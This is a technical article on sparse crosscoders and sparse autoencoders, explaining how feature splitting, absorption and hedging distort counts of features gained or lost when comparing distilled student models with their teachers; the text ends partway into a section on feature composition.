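# Feature splitting and absorption as obstacles to one-to-one comparison of teacher and student models

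## What a crosscoder comparison counts as a gained or lost feature

A sparse crosscoder is a tool for comparing the internals of two or more neural networks. It describes them all with one shared list of learned components and gives each component a separate weight in each network. Researchers use it for model diffing, the study of what further training changes inside a network. A component with weight in only one network looks like something that training added or removed. Several studies have interpreted such components that way, including some on distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. This interpretation depends on the components matching the concepts that the networks represent, and two well-known phenomena, feature splitting and feature absorption, can disrupt that match.

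### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. Crosscoder studies mostly take these vectors from the residual stream near the middle of the network. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

A single number in an activation vector seldom corresponds to anything recognisable, but a direction more often does. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the hypothesis that later work builds on. Each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ in the space of activations, and when several features are present the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The classic example is that, in word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman"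 gives roughly "queen".

A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, though the features interfere with each other somewhat. The interference is low if each feature is rare, because few features are then present at once. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition and produced it in very small networks. Given five features and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important features when all five were common. Once the features were rare enough, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

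"Feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but did not commit to it. A looser definition is enough for comparing networks: a feature is a property that a network represents or uses, whatever tool finds it. None of these definitions settles how specific a feature should be, so "mathematics", "algebra" and "quadratic equations" could all qualify.

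### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover feature directions from one network's activations, with no labels to guide it. It has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector $a$ it computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat a = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec},$$

where $\sigma$ typically sets negative values to zero and $\hat a$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $a$. Each entry of $f$ belongs to one latent. A latent is thus a pair: a rule for when it fires, which sits in the encoder, and a direction that it writes into the reconstruction, which sits in the decoder. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and it usually has many more members than the activation vector has dimensions.

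Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|a-\hat a\|^2$ plus a term that favours sparsity, so that only a few latents fire on any token. If features are stored in superposition and few are present at a time, a description with few active latents may find them. But the loss has no term for meaning, so a latent matches a human concept only to the extent that sparse reconstruction happens to favour the match.

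### Distillation and the two comparisons

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce the behavior of a teacher network, which is usually larger. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) traces the method to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 2015. In one common form for language models, the student trains on solutions written by the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers have adopted on-policy distillation.

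Researchers can compare the teacher with the student to find what the student did not take over, or compare the student before and after training to find what the training changed. Baek and Tegmark made the before-and-after comparison for distilled models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues fitted one crosscoder jointly to the teacher, the student before training and the student after training.

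Comparing a student before and after training is easier than comparing it with its teacher. In the runs of Yu and colleagues, the activations of the two student checkpoints differed by only 7–12% of their norm. The teacher can differ from the student much more. In two of their three settings, its residual stream had 3,584 dimensions and the student's had 1,536. Most of what researchers know about crosscoder errors comes from base models and their chat-tuned versions. These pairs resemble a student before and after training far more than they resemble a teacher and a student, so applying the findings to teacher and student is an inference.

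### One code, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder at Anthropic. Call the two networks A and B, where A is the teacher or the student before training and B is the student after training. Both networks process the same text, and on a given token $x$ they produce activations $h^A(x)$ and $h^B(x)$. The crosscoder computes one firing strength for each latent $j$ from both of them,

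$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^A\cdot h^A(x) + e_j^B\cdot h^B(x) + b_j\big),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then rebuilds each network's activation with that network's own decoder vectors:

$$\hat h^A(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^A + b^A, \qquad \hat h^B(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^B + b^B.$$

Each latent has a single activation shared by both networks, so any difference between them has to show up in the decoder vectors $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$. As Lindsey and colleagues point out, a crosscoder therefore treats a feature as the same in two places if it is active on the same data, even if its direction differs.

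The original training loss adds the two reconstruction errors and an L1 penalty:

$$L = \|h^A-\hat h^A\|^2 + \|h^B-\hat h^B\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^A\|+\|d_j^B\|\big).$$

The penalty multiplies each active latent's activation by the sum of its decoder norms, and $\lambda$ scales the total. Apart from this term, a crosscoder is an ordinary SAE trained on the two networks' concatenated activation vectors. Such an SAE would multiply each activation by $\sqrt{\|d_j^A\|^2+\|d_j^B\|^2}$ instead. For a latent with a decoder norm of 1 in network B and 0.1 in network A, removing the smaller decoder vector lowers the SAE's multiplier from 1.005 to 1. It lowers the crosscoder's from 1.1 to 1, a reduction about twenty times as large. The sum of norms therefore pushes weak decoder vectors towards zero and produces latents that belong to one network. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that the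 square-root form may be preferable when finding such latents is not the aim.

The main alternative is BatchTopK, which replaces the L1 penalty with a selection step. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) applied it to crosscoders. For a batch of $n$ inputs, the crosscoder computes $f_j(\|d_j^A\|+\|d_j^B\|)$ for every latent on every input, keeps the $nk$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so that on average $k$ latents stay active per input. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection. Decoder norms still affect which latents stay active, but no term in the loss penalizes them. Yu and colleagues use BatchTopK, while Baek and Tegmark use the L1 penalty.

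### Relative decoder norm

To find out which network a latent belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two decoder vectors. Two scores are in use, and both run from 0 to 1. The first is B's share of the total:

$$\frac{\|d_j^B\|}{\|d_j^A\|+\|d_j^B\|}.$$

Baek and Tegmark introduced it as the normalized relative norm. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, took it over for a comparison of fine-tuning methods. The second score, which Minder and colleagues use, divides the difference by the larger norm:

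$$\Delta_{norm}(j) = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^B\|-\|d_j^A\|}{\max(\|d_j^A\|,\|d_j^B\|)}\right).$$

On either score 0 means that only A has the latent, 1 means that only B has it, and 0.5 means equal norms. Between those points they disagree:

| Norm in A as a fraction of norm in B | Share | $\Delta_{norm}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
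| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The usual cut-offs apply to the second score. Minder and colleagues call a latent exclusive to one model if it scores 0–0.1 or 0.9–1.0, and shared if it scores 0.4–0.6. So a latent can count as exclusive to B even if its decoder vector in A is a fifth as long as its vector in B. Latents between 0.1 and 0.4, or between 0.6 and 0.9, are unclassified.

The midpoint is also a less reliable sign of equal sharing than it seems. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in their chat model than in its base model, which shifted the whole distribution of scores to the right. Differences in network width also affect the share, because the versions in use measure length with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries. When a vector of fixed Euclidean length is spread evenly over its entries, its L1 norm grows with the square root of their number. For a teacher with 3,584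 dimensions and a student with 1,536, an evenly shared latent would give the teacher a share of about 0.60. Yu and colleagues correct for this by dividing each norm by the square root of the network's width. With three networks in one crosscoder, an evenly shared latent gives each a share of one third, and they say that a network dominates a latent when its share exceeds 0.5.

### The three-peaked histogram

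Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they plotted the relative decoder norms, the latents formed three obvious clusters, a large one in the middle and a small one at each end. Each small cluster held between four and five thousand latents, at most half a percent of the dictionary. The researchers interpreted these latents as features "learned, or forgotten, during finetuning".

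Some examples fitted that reading well. Several latents exclusive to the base model were for kinds of human-assistant conversation that Claude's training discourages. But Lindsey and colleagues said they had picked the examples by hand and that most of the exclusive latents had no immediate interpretation. They presented the whole report as preliminary work, comparable to results shared at a lab meeting. In the middle cluster, the two decoder vectors nearly always pointed the same way, which they took to mean that the latent represented the same concept in both models. For a few thousand latents, the correlation between the vectors was very low or even negative. They suspected that the fine-tuned model used an existing concept in a new way in these cases, but did not investigate further.

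Within weeks, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) published *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using 400 million tokens of web text and chat logs. The same three groups appeared, but unevenly, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model. The researchers could not tell whether the imbalance came from Gemma or their training set-up. They also used a wider band for shared latents, from 0.3 to 0.7. The crosscoder accounted for only about 78% of the variance in either model's activations, so a feature can be missing from the dictionary and still be present in the network.

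A commenter on the post suggested a different explanation for a latent that only the base model has. Fine-tuning might make a feature active all the time, and the crosscoder would then fold it into the decoder's constant term $b^B$. The latent would look lost even though the fine-tuned model still had the feature. Minder and colleagues later studied the same pair of models and concluded that the L1 penalty produces the clean three-way split.

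Three peaks do not always appear, even with that penalty. Baek and Tegmark found most latents near 0.5, with counts falling roughly exponentially towards 0 and 1, as did Shi and colleagues. This distribution has no gap in which to place a threshold. Baek and Tegmark inspected the latents with the 100 highest and 100 lowest scores.

### Two ways to count gains and losses

A gained feature is present in the student but absent from the network it is compared with, and a lost feature is the reverse. When that network is the teacher, the student may never have had the "lost" feature. The comparison counts latents with decoder scores near 1 as gained and those near 0 as lost.

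Yu and colleagues instead count a latent as gained or lost if it fires at least 10 times in one checkpoint of the student and never in the other, over the same 3 million held-out tokens. A crosscoder doesn't normally show which checkpoint a latent fires in, because it computes one firing strength for all its networks together. Their swap readout gets this information by feeding one checkpoint's activations into both student inputs, leaving the teacher's input unchanged, and recording which latents fire. They then repeat this with the other checkpoint. The firing test is stricter than the decoder test in one respect, because a single firing in the other checkpoint rules a latent out, while the decoder test allows a contribution a fifth as large. Neither test detects a latent that merely fires half as often after training.

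### The assumption behind the count

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in one dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in another. In an example from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), a small dictionary may have a single latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry.

Feature absorption occurs when a general latent stops firing wherever a more specific latent fires, because the specific latent has taken over its contribution and the dictionary can use one fewer active latent. Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words starting with S that did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word supplied the first-letter information instead.

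The scores and counts describe latents, so using them to claim that a student gained or lost features assumes that each concept corresponds to one latent in both networks. Suppose a teacher separates algebra from geometry and its student has only a general representation of mathematics. A crosscoder could learn two teacher-only latents and one student-only latent. The count would then be two features lost and one gained, although both networks represent mathematics.

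## How splitting and absorption break a match between two dictionaries

The simplest way to compare a teacher with its student, which needs no crosscoder, is to train one SAE on each network, run both over the same text, and pair each teacher latent with the most similar student latent, using every latent at most once. Pairs with a similarity above some threshold, say 0.7, count as shared features. Unmatched teacher latents count as lost features, and unmatched student latents count as gained features. Splitting and absorption both cause false losses and gains, and simple models of the two show how large these errors get.

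### Comparing latents by when they fire

An obvious measure of similarity is the cosine between two decoder vectors, but it requires both vectors to lie in the same space. That rules it out when the teacher's and student's activations have different numbers of dimensions. Firing patterns do not have this problem. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the activation similarity of latents $j$ and $k$ as

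$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{E[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}},$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the strength with which latent $j$ fires on token $x$ and $E$ is the average over tokens. This is the cosine between two long lists of firing strengths, with one entry per token. It is uncentred, meaning that the formula does not subtract the averages first. Firing strengths are never negative, so the result runs from 0, for latents that never fire together, to 1, for latents that always fire together in the same proportion.

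Suvorikova and colleagues apply the measure to SAEs of the same network. But the formula uses only firing strengths on shared tokens, so it also works for a teacher and a student that tokenize text the same way.

### Splitting

Suppose the teacher's dictionary has one latent for mathematics, which fires with strength $z(x)$, and the student's dictionary has several narrower latents that divide the same tokens among them. Each narrower latent fires exactly as strongly as the teacher's latent on its share of the tokens and not at all on the rest. Suvorikova and colleagues use this model of splitting, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting in much the same way.

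Call the broad latent the parent and the narrow ones its children. Let child $i$ hold a share $s_i$ of the parent's squared activation, so that $E[h_i^2] = s_i E[z^2]$. Wherever the child fires, it fires as strongly as the parent, so the product $z h_i$ equals $h_i^2$ on every token. Therefore

$$\rho(\text{parent}, i) = \frac{s_i E[z^2]}{\sqrt{E[z^2]\cdot s_i E[z^2]}} = \sqrt{s_i}.$$

Some examples, with the threshold at 0.7:

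| Shares of the student's latents | Similarity to the teacher's latent | Result of matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.77, 0.55, 0.32 | one match, two false gains |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71, 0.71 | one match, one false gain |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 each | one false loss, four false gains |

In the uneven three-way split, the largest child pairs with the parent, and the other two look like new features the student learned. In the even four-way split, no child passes the threshold, so the student seems to have lost the mathematics feature and gained four new ones, although both dictionaries carry exactly the same information about mathematics. If the teacher has the finer dictionary, the unmatched children look like features the student lost.

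Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. A threshold of 0.7 requires a share of at least 0.49. A threshold of 0.3 would accept all three children in the first row, but one-to-one pairing would still leave two of them unmatched. The lower threshold would also accept a latent that covers only 9% of the parent as a match for it.

Similarity depends on the latent's share of the parent's squared activation, so strong firings count for more than weak ones. If quadratic equations make up 20% of the parent's tokens, and the parent fires twice as strongly on them as on other mathematics, they account for half of its squared activation. A latent that fires only on quadratic equations would then match the parent with a similarity of 0.71, despite missing four-fifths of its tokens.

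The result also depends on the measure. In this model, every child feature has the same decoder direction as the parent, so if the two networks share a space, the decoder cosine between the parent and each child is 1. A researcher who compared decoders would find a match for the parent even in the four-way split, and would report three features gained and none lost. Real child features may add directions of their own. If a child adds a component perpendicular to the parent's direction and equally long, the cosine falls to 0.71.

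Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, so neither can substitute for the other. If one latent fires only when a feature is weak and another only when it is strong, and both write the same direction, their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. The values are reversed when two latents always fire together but write perpendicular directions.

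Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of splitting in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. One SAE had two latents for words beginning with L, one for lowercase "l" and one for capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raised it by about 0.08 and later ones by less than 0.01 each.

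They did not consider this kind of split a fault in itself, since both latents are easy to recognise. It becomes a problem when the other dictionary has only one latent for L. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs, and *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that larger dictionaries make splitting worse. Two SAEs with different sizes or sparsity can therefore represent L differently even if the networks they were trained on do not.

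### Why sparsity rewards absorption

The general latent disappears in the splitting model, but under absorption it remains and fails to fire on some inputs that contain its feature. These gaps reduce the sparsity penalty. For example, the specific feature "is the word *short*" never occurs without the general feature "starts with S". If the general and specific features have perpendicular unit directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, the activation on "short" is $f_1 + f_2$. Two separate latents with unit decoders each fire with strength 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2. A single merged latent with the unit direction $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ fires with strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about 1.41. The reconstruction is the same, so the merged latent gives the lower loss.

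The general latent still has to cover all the other S-words, so it stays in the dictionary and merely stops firing on "short". Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which absorption increases gradually. A number $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and the two latents have these weights:

| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
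| Specific latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

When only the general feature is present, the general latent fires with strength 1 and reconstructs $f_1$. When both are present, the general latent fires with strength $1-\delta$ and the specific one with strength 1. Their sum is $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$. Reconstruction is thus perfect for every value of $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is, the expected L1 cost is

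$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

The cost falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, and full absorption is cheapest.

This calculation ignores the length of the specific latent's decoder, which grows to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. Crosscoders include decoder length in their sparsity penalty, so the penalty on a token with both features is $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so absorption still reduces the penalty, but by less than in the proof.

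The proof compares solutions along one path and does not show that training follows it. To test this, Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing wherever the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's latent had a decoder that mixed both directions. The two unrelated features were unaffected.

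Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied slightly, its latent still fired when the specific feature was present, but with strength 0.22 instead of 1. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired with strength 0.67. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, also showed clear absorption. With a fixed number of active latents, merging two into one leaves room for another.

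### How absorption changes a match

Suppose the teacher's dictionary has separate latents for the general and the specific feature, while absorption occurs in the student's. Let $\varphi$ be the share of the general latent's squared activation that falls on tokens with the specific feature. If every firing is equally strong, this is the share of its firings. The student's general latent keeps the remaining $1-\varphi$, so by the same reasoning as for splitting, its similarity to the teacher's general latent is $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$. The similarity between the teacher's general latent and the student's merged latent is $\sqrt\varphi$. Suvorikova and colleagues derive both results.

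| Share absorbed | Teacher's general latent and student's general latent | Teacher's general latent and student's merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 40% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.89 |

If absorption removes 20% of the tokens on which the student's general latent would fire, the latent still matches the teacher's, so the student appears to share the feature but use it less. If absorption removes 60%, the similarity between the two latents falls below the matching threshold. The student then appears to have lost the general feature, and its own general latent, which is now unmatched, appears to be a new feature.

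In the last column, at 60%, the teacher's general latent is more similar to the merged latent than to its real counterpart. A researcher who matched each latent to its nearest neighbour would therefore pair "starts with S" with "short". One-to-one pairing avoids this error if it takes the most similar pairs first, because the teacher's specific latent has a similarity of 1 with the merged latent and is therefore matched with it.

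Absorption lowers the decoder cosine of a different latent, the merged one, because its decoder changes. Its cosine with the original specific direction is 0.71 when the two contributions are equal. The general latent's decoder does not change, so its cosine with its counterpart remains 1. Suvorikova and colleagues describe both splitting and absorption with transport plans, which can divide one latent among several partners instead of forcing a single match.

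### The first-letter experiments

To measure absorption in real language models, Chanin and colleagues needed a feature with known right answers, so they chose the first letter of a word. Their prompts gave the model a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter it had to give. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the network's activations, and looked for the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Most of the work used Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, but they also trained SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

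No SAE's first-letter latents classified words as well as the probes did. In SAEs with few active latents per token, these latents tended to be right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents per token, they tended to catch more words but fire wrongly more often.

When one latent fails to fire on a word, another can supply the missing feature. The S latent had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on the word "short". The "short" latent's decoder had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the S latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

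Chanin and colleagues then set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the score of the correct letter fell relative to the average of the other letters. The effect was above 6 for the "short" latent and well below 0.5 for every other latent. It vanished when they removed the S direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test. This is good evidence that the model's answer depended on the S component of that latent rather than on something else about the word.

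To calculate an absorption rate, they first identified the main latent for each letter, or several if the feature had split. They then took the words that the probe classified correctly but on which no main latent fired. Such a word counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the answer had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of all words that the probe classified correctly.

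Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity, and varied widely between letters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports mean rates of up to about 0.35 for these experiments. Chanin and colleagues note that the measure is conservative because it misses general latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has moved the letter information from the word to the position where it will write the answer, so changing latents at the word has little effect.

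A rate of 0.35 may seem too low to break many matches. If only one dictionary absorbs and all firings are equally strong, the similarity is $\sqrt{0.65} = 0.81$, comfortably above 0.7. In practice, both dictionaries absorb. If each general latent loses a share $\varphi$ of its firings and the gaps are independent of each other, the two fire together on a share $(1-\varphi)^2$ of the tokens, and their similarity is

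$$\frac{(1-\varphi)^2}{1-\varphi} = 1-\varphi.$$

At 0.35, this gives a similarity of 0.65, and the match fails. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, because common words are likely to have their own latents in both dictionaries. If the gaps coincide exactly, the similarity is 1. The first-letter rate also gives rare and common words the same weight, while activation similarity depends on how often they occur in the text. The rate alone is therefore not enough to determine how many matches fail.

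It is also not entirely clear what counts as an error. The experiments measure absorption against probes trained on human labels, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* stresses that these are not the model's own units. A dictionary can differ from a human list of features and still describe the model correctly. This uncertainty matters less for matching, because two dictionaries that assign "short" differently will disagree whichever is right.

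### SAEBench's revised measure

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) modified the absorption measure for *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, so that it would detect more kinds of absorption. When they inspected SAEs by hand, they found that general latents often fired weakly instead of not firing at all, and that several other latents often made up the difference together. The original measure would have missed cases with one or both of these patterns, which were most of the cases of absorption in some SAEs.

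The revised measure drops the step of setting latents to zero. It looks instead at how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, which researchers can calculate at any layer. For a given word, let $M$ be the total contribution of the main first-letter latents and $A$ the total contribution of the latents that count as absorbing. The absorption score is

$$\frac{A}{A+M}.$$

If the main latents contribute 0.2 and the others 0.8, the score is 0.8. The original measure would record no absorption in that case, because a main latent fired. A word scores zero if the main latents account for all of the activation's component along the probe's direction. The final figure is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. The published charts show 1 minus this figure so that higher is better.

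Karvonen and colleagues set no minimum contribution and no limit on the number of absorbing latents, so every latent outside the main group with a positive contribution counts, however small. Their measure picks up absorption by many latents at once, but it may also pick up latents that point slightly along the probe's direction by chance. Its scores are not interchangeable with those from the other measure.

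The general trends still agree. Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption increased with dictionary size in every design, though only slightly in the one with nested dictionaries. It was lower when more latents were active per token.

They also found that, on tests like this one, results for Pythia-160M followed substantially different patterns from those for Gemma 2 2B, a much larger model. They attributed the difference to the smaller model's weaker knowledge of spelling and other tested concepts. A first-letter test on a teacher and a small student might likewise give different scores because the student spells badly, and a researcher could mistake this for a difference between the dictionaries.

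### Feature hedging

Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that small dictionaries have a different problem, called feature hedging. When a dictionary has no room for a feature, any latents correlated with that feature take on part of its direction.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | pressure for sparsity | pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
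| Relation between the features | one implies the other | any correlation |
| Features with their own latent | both | only one |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | wider | narrower |
| Effect on encoder and decoder | different in each | the same in both |

A simple demonstration uses two perpendicular features and a single latent. The first feature occurs 25% of the time, and the second occurs only with the first, in a fifth of those cases. Ideally, the latent would represent only the first feature. After training, its direction also contains the second, with about a quarter of the weight of the first.

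A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. For a latent with the same encoder and decoder direction $l$ and no constant term, the reconstruction error is smallest when $E[(l\cdot a)^2]$ is largest. The best direction is then the leading eigenvector of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05\end{pmatrix},$$

whose entries are the probabilities that each feature, or both together, are present. That eigenvector is proportional to $(1, 0.24)$. The mixture simply is the best that one latent can do.

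A stronger L1 penalty does not help in this case, because the second feature never occurs alone, so including it in the latent causes no extra firings. When the second feature could sometimes occur alone, a strong penalty removed the mixing. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent acquired a negative component of the second feature, which the penalty did not remove.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tested for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, which had between 128 and 65,536 latents, and continuing training. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder vectors should lose the components that the new latents now cover. They measured how far the old decoder vectors moved along the new latents' directions and subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging was far greater in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096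 latents or fewer, but it was above zero in all of them. It was also higher with BatchTopK than with the L1 penalty.

In one trial, adding a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 produced a latent that fired on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. Among the old latents, one for "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use, lost the largest component of the new latent. The "rel" latent had apparently represented part of the CSS feature previously.

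Hedging alone may barely affect the match for the feature that has a latent. In the two-feature example, the cosine between the mixed and clean directions is still 0.97, though many small components could together lower it. The feature without a latent is the more serious problem. If the student's dictionary has a latent for CSS links and the teacher's has only a latent for "rel", matching counts CSS links as a feature the student gained, even though the teacher represents them too.

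Giving the two SAEs the same number of latents does not guarantee a fair comparison either. A large teacher probably represents more features than its small student, so a dictionary of the same size has fewer latents per feature in the teacher. If the trends seen with dictionary width also hold for this ratio, the teacher's dictionary should hedge more and the student's should split and absorb more. The student would then appear to have finer concepts than its teacher even if the reverse were true.

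## What a crosscoder does when one model draws finer distinctions

A crosscoder needs no matching step because every latent already has a decoder vector for each network. But when the networks divide a concept differently, training still determines how many latents represent it, using a loss that measures only reconstruction error and sparsity. As a result, a real difference between the networks can end up inside latents that look shared, or a concept that both networks have can end up in latents that look exclusive to one.

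### Two kinds of refusal

Suppose a teacher distinguishes refusing a dangerous request from refusing for lack of knowledge, while its student has only a general representation of refusing. Let $c$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors. The teacher's activation contains $c+c_1$ on the first kind of refusal and $c+c_2$ on the second. The student's contains $c$ on both. The figures for this hypothetical example come from putting the vectors into the sparsity penalty by hand, not from a trained crosscoder.

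At least three sets of latents reconstruct both networks exactly, with every active latent firing at strength 1:

| Solution | Latents | Active per refusal | L1 penalty | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a shared latent for $c$, teacher-only latents for $c_1$ and $c_2$ | 3 | 2 | 3 | two features lost |
| B: two latents that write $c+c_1$ or $c+c_2$ in the teacher and $c$ in the student | 2 | 1 | 2.41 | no difference |
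| C: teacher-only latents for $c+c_1$ and $c+c_2$, a student-only latent for $c$ | 3 | 2 | 2.41 | two features lost, one gained |

Solution A describes the situation correctly. Its shared latent adds 2 to the sparsity penalty, one for each decoder vector, and its teacher-only latent adds 1, for a total of 3. In solution B, the single active latent has a decoder vector of length $\sqrt2$ in the teacher and 1 in the student, so the penalty is 2.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours B. BatchTopK also favours B, because B needs one active latent and A needs two. The square-root penalty of an ordinary SAE favours B as well, since it is $\sqrt3 = 1.73$ for B and 2.41 for A.

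Solution B is possible because a latent's firing strength depends on both networks' activations. The encoder can detect $c_1$ or $c_2$ in the teacher's activations without using the student's, and the student's decoder vector is $c$ for both latents. The first latent fires only on dangerous requests and has a substantial decoder vector in the student, so a researcher who read the texts it fires on would probably conclude, wrongly, that the student has a feature for refusing dangerous requests.

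The mismatch is hard to detect from the decoder norms. The teacher's share of the total norm is 0.59, and $\Delta_{norm}$, measured from the teacher's side, is 0.65. This puts the latent just outside the 0.4–0.6 band that Minder and colleagues use for shared latents, in the range they leave unclassified, but inside the 0.3–0.7 band used in the open-source replication. This matters for distillation because Yu and colleagues use shares close to one half as part of their evidence that a warm-up on the teacher's text gave the student no new features.

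The preference for B does not depend on the finer components being as strong as the common one. If the teacher writes $c + t\,c_1$ or $c + t\,c_2$, solution A costs $2+t$ and solution B costs $1+\sqrt{1+t^2}$, which is always less:

| Strength of the finer component, $t$ | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Teacher's share in B | $\Delta_{norm}$ in B | Cosine between B's two teacher vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
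| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.12 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.41 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 7.00 | 6.10 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

The latents in B would count as teacher-only only if the finer component were about five times as strong as the common one.

When only the teacher draws the distinction, its two decoder vectors differ more than the student's do. In the original example, the student's vectors are identical, while the teacher's have a cosine of 0.5. This contrast makes the case recognisable, because the vectors would be nearly parallel in both networks if each had only a general feature that the crosscoder had split, and would differ in both if each drew the distinction. Noise would blur the pattern in a trained crosscoder, so the most a researcher could expect is a cosine near 1 in the student and a clearly lower one in the teacher.

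This test compares vectors only within the same network, so it also works when the teacher and student have different widths. Comparing a latent's teacher vector with its student vector is less informative. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary "dense" network with a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Many latents had similar decoder norms in the two networks but a cosine near zero between their decoder vectors. The paper concludes that the standard crosscoder overestimates shared structure when activations differ substantially. That may be right, but there is no reason to expect two networks trained from different starting points to use the same direction for the same concept, so the cosine could be low even when a latent represents the same concept in both.

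### Combinations, gaps and missing distinctions

*Tree SAE* uses the term "feature composition" for the single-network counterpart of solution B. For example, an SAE learns one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". The combined latent can give the same reconstruction with fewer active latents.

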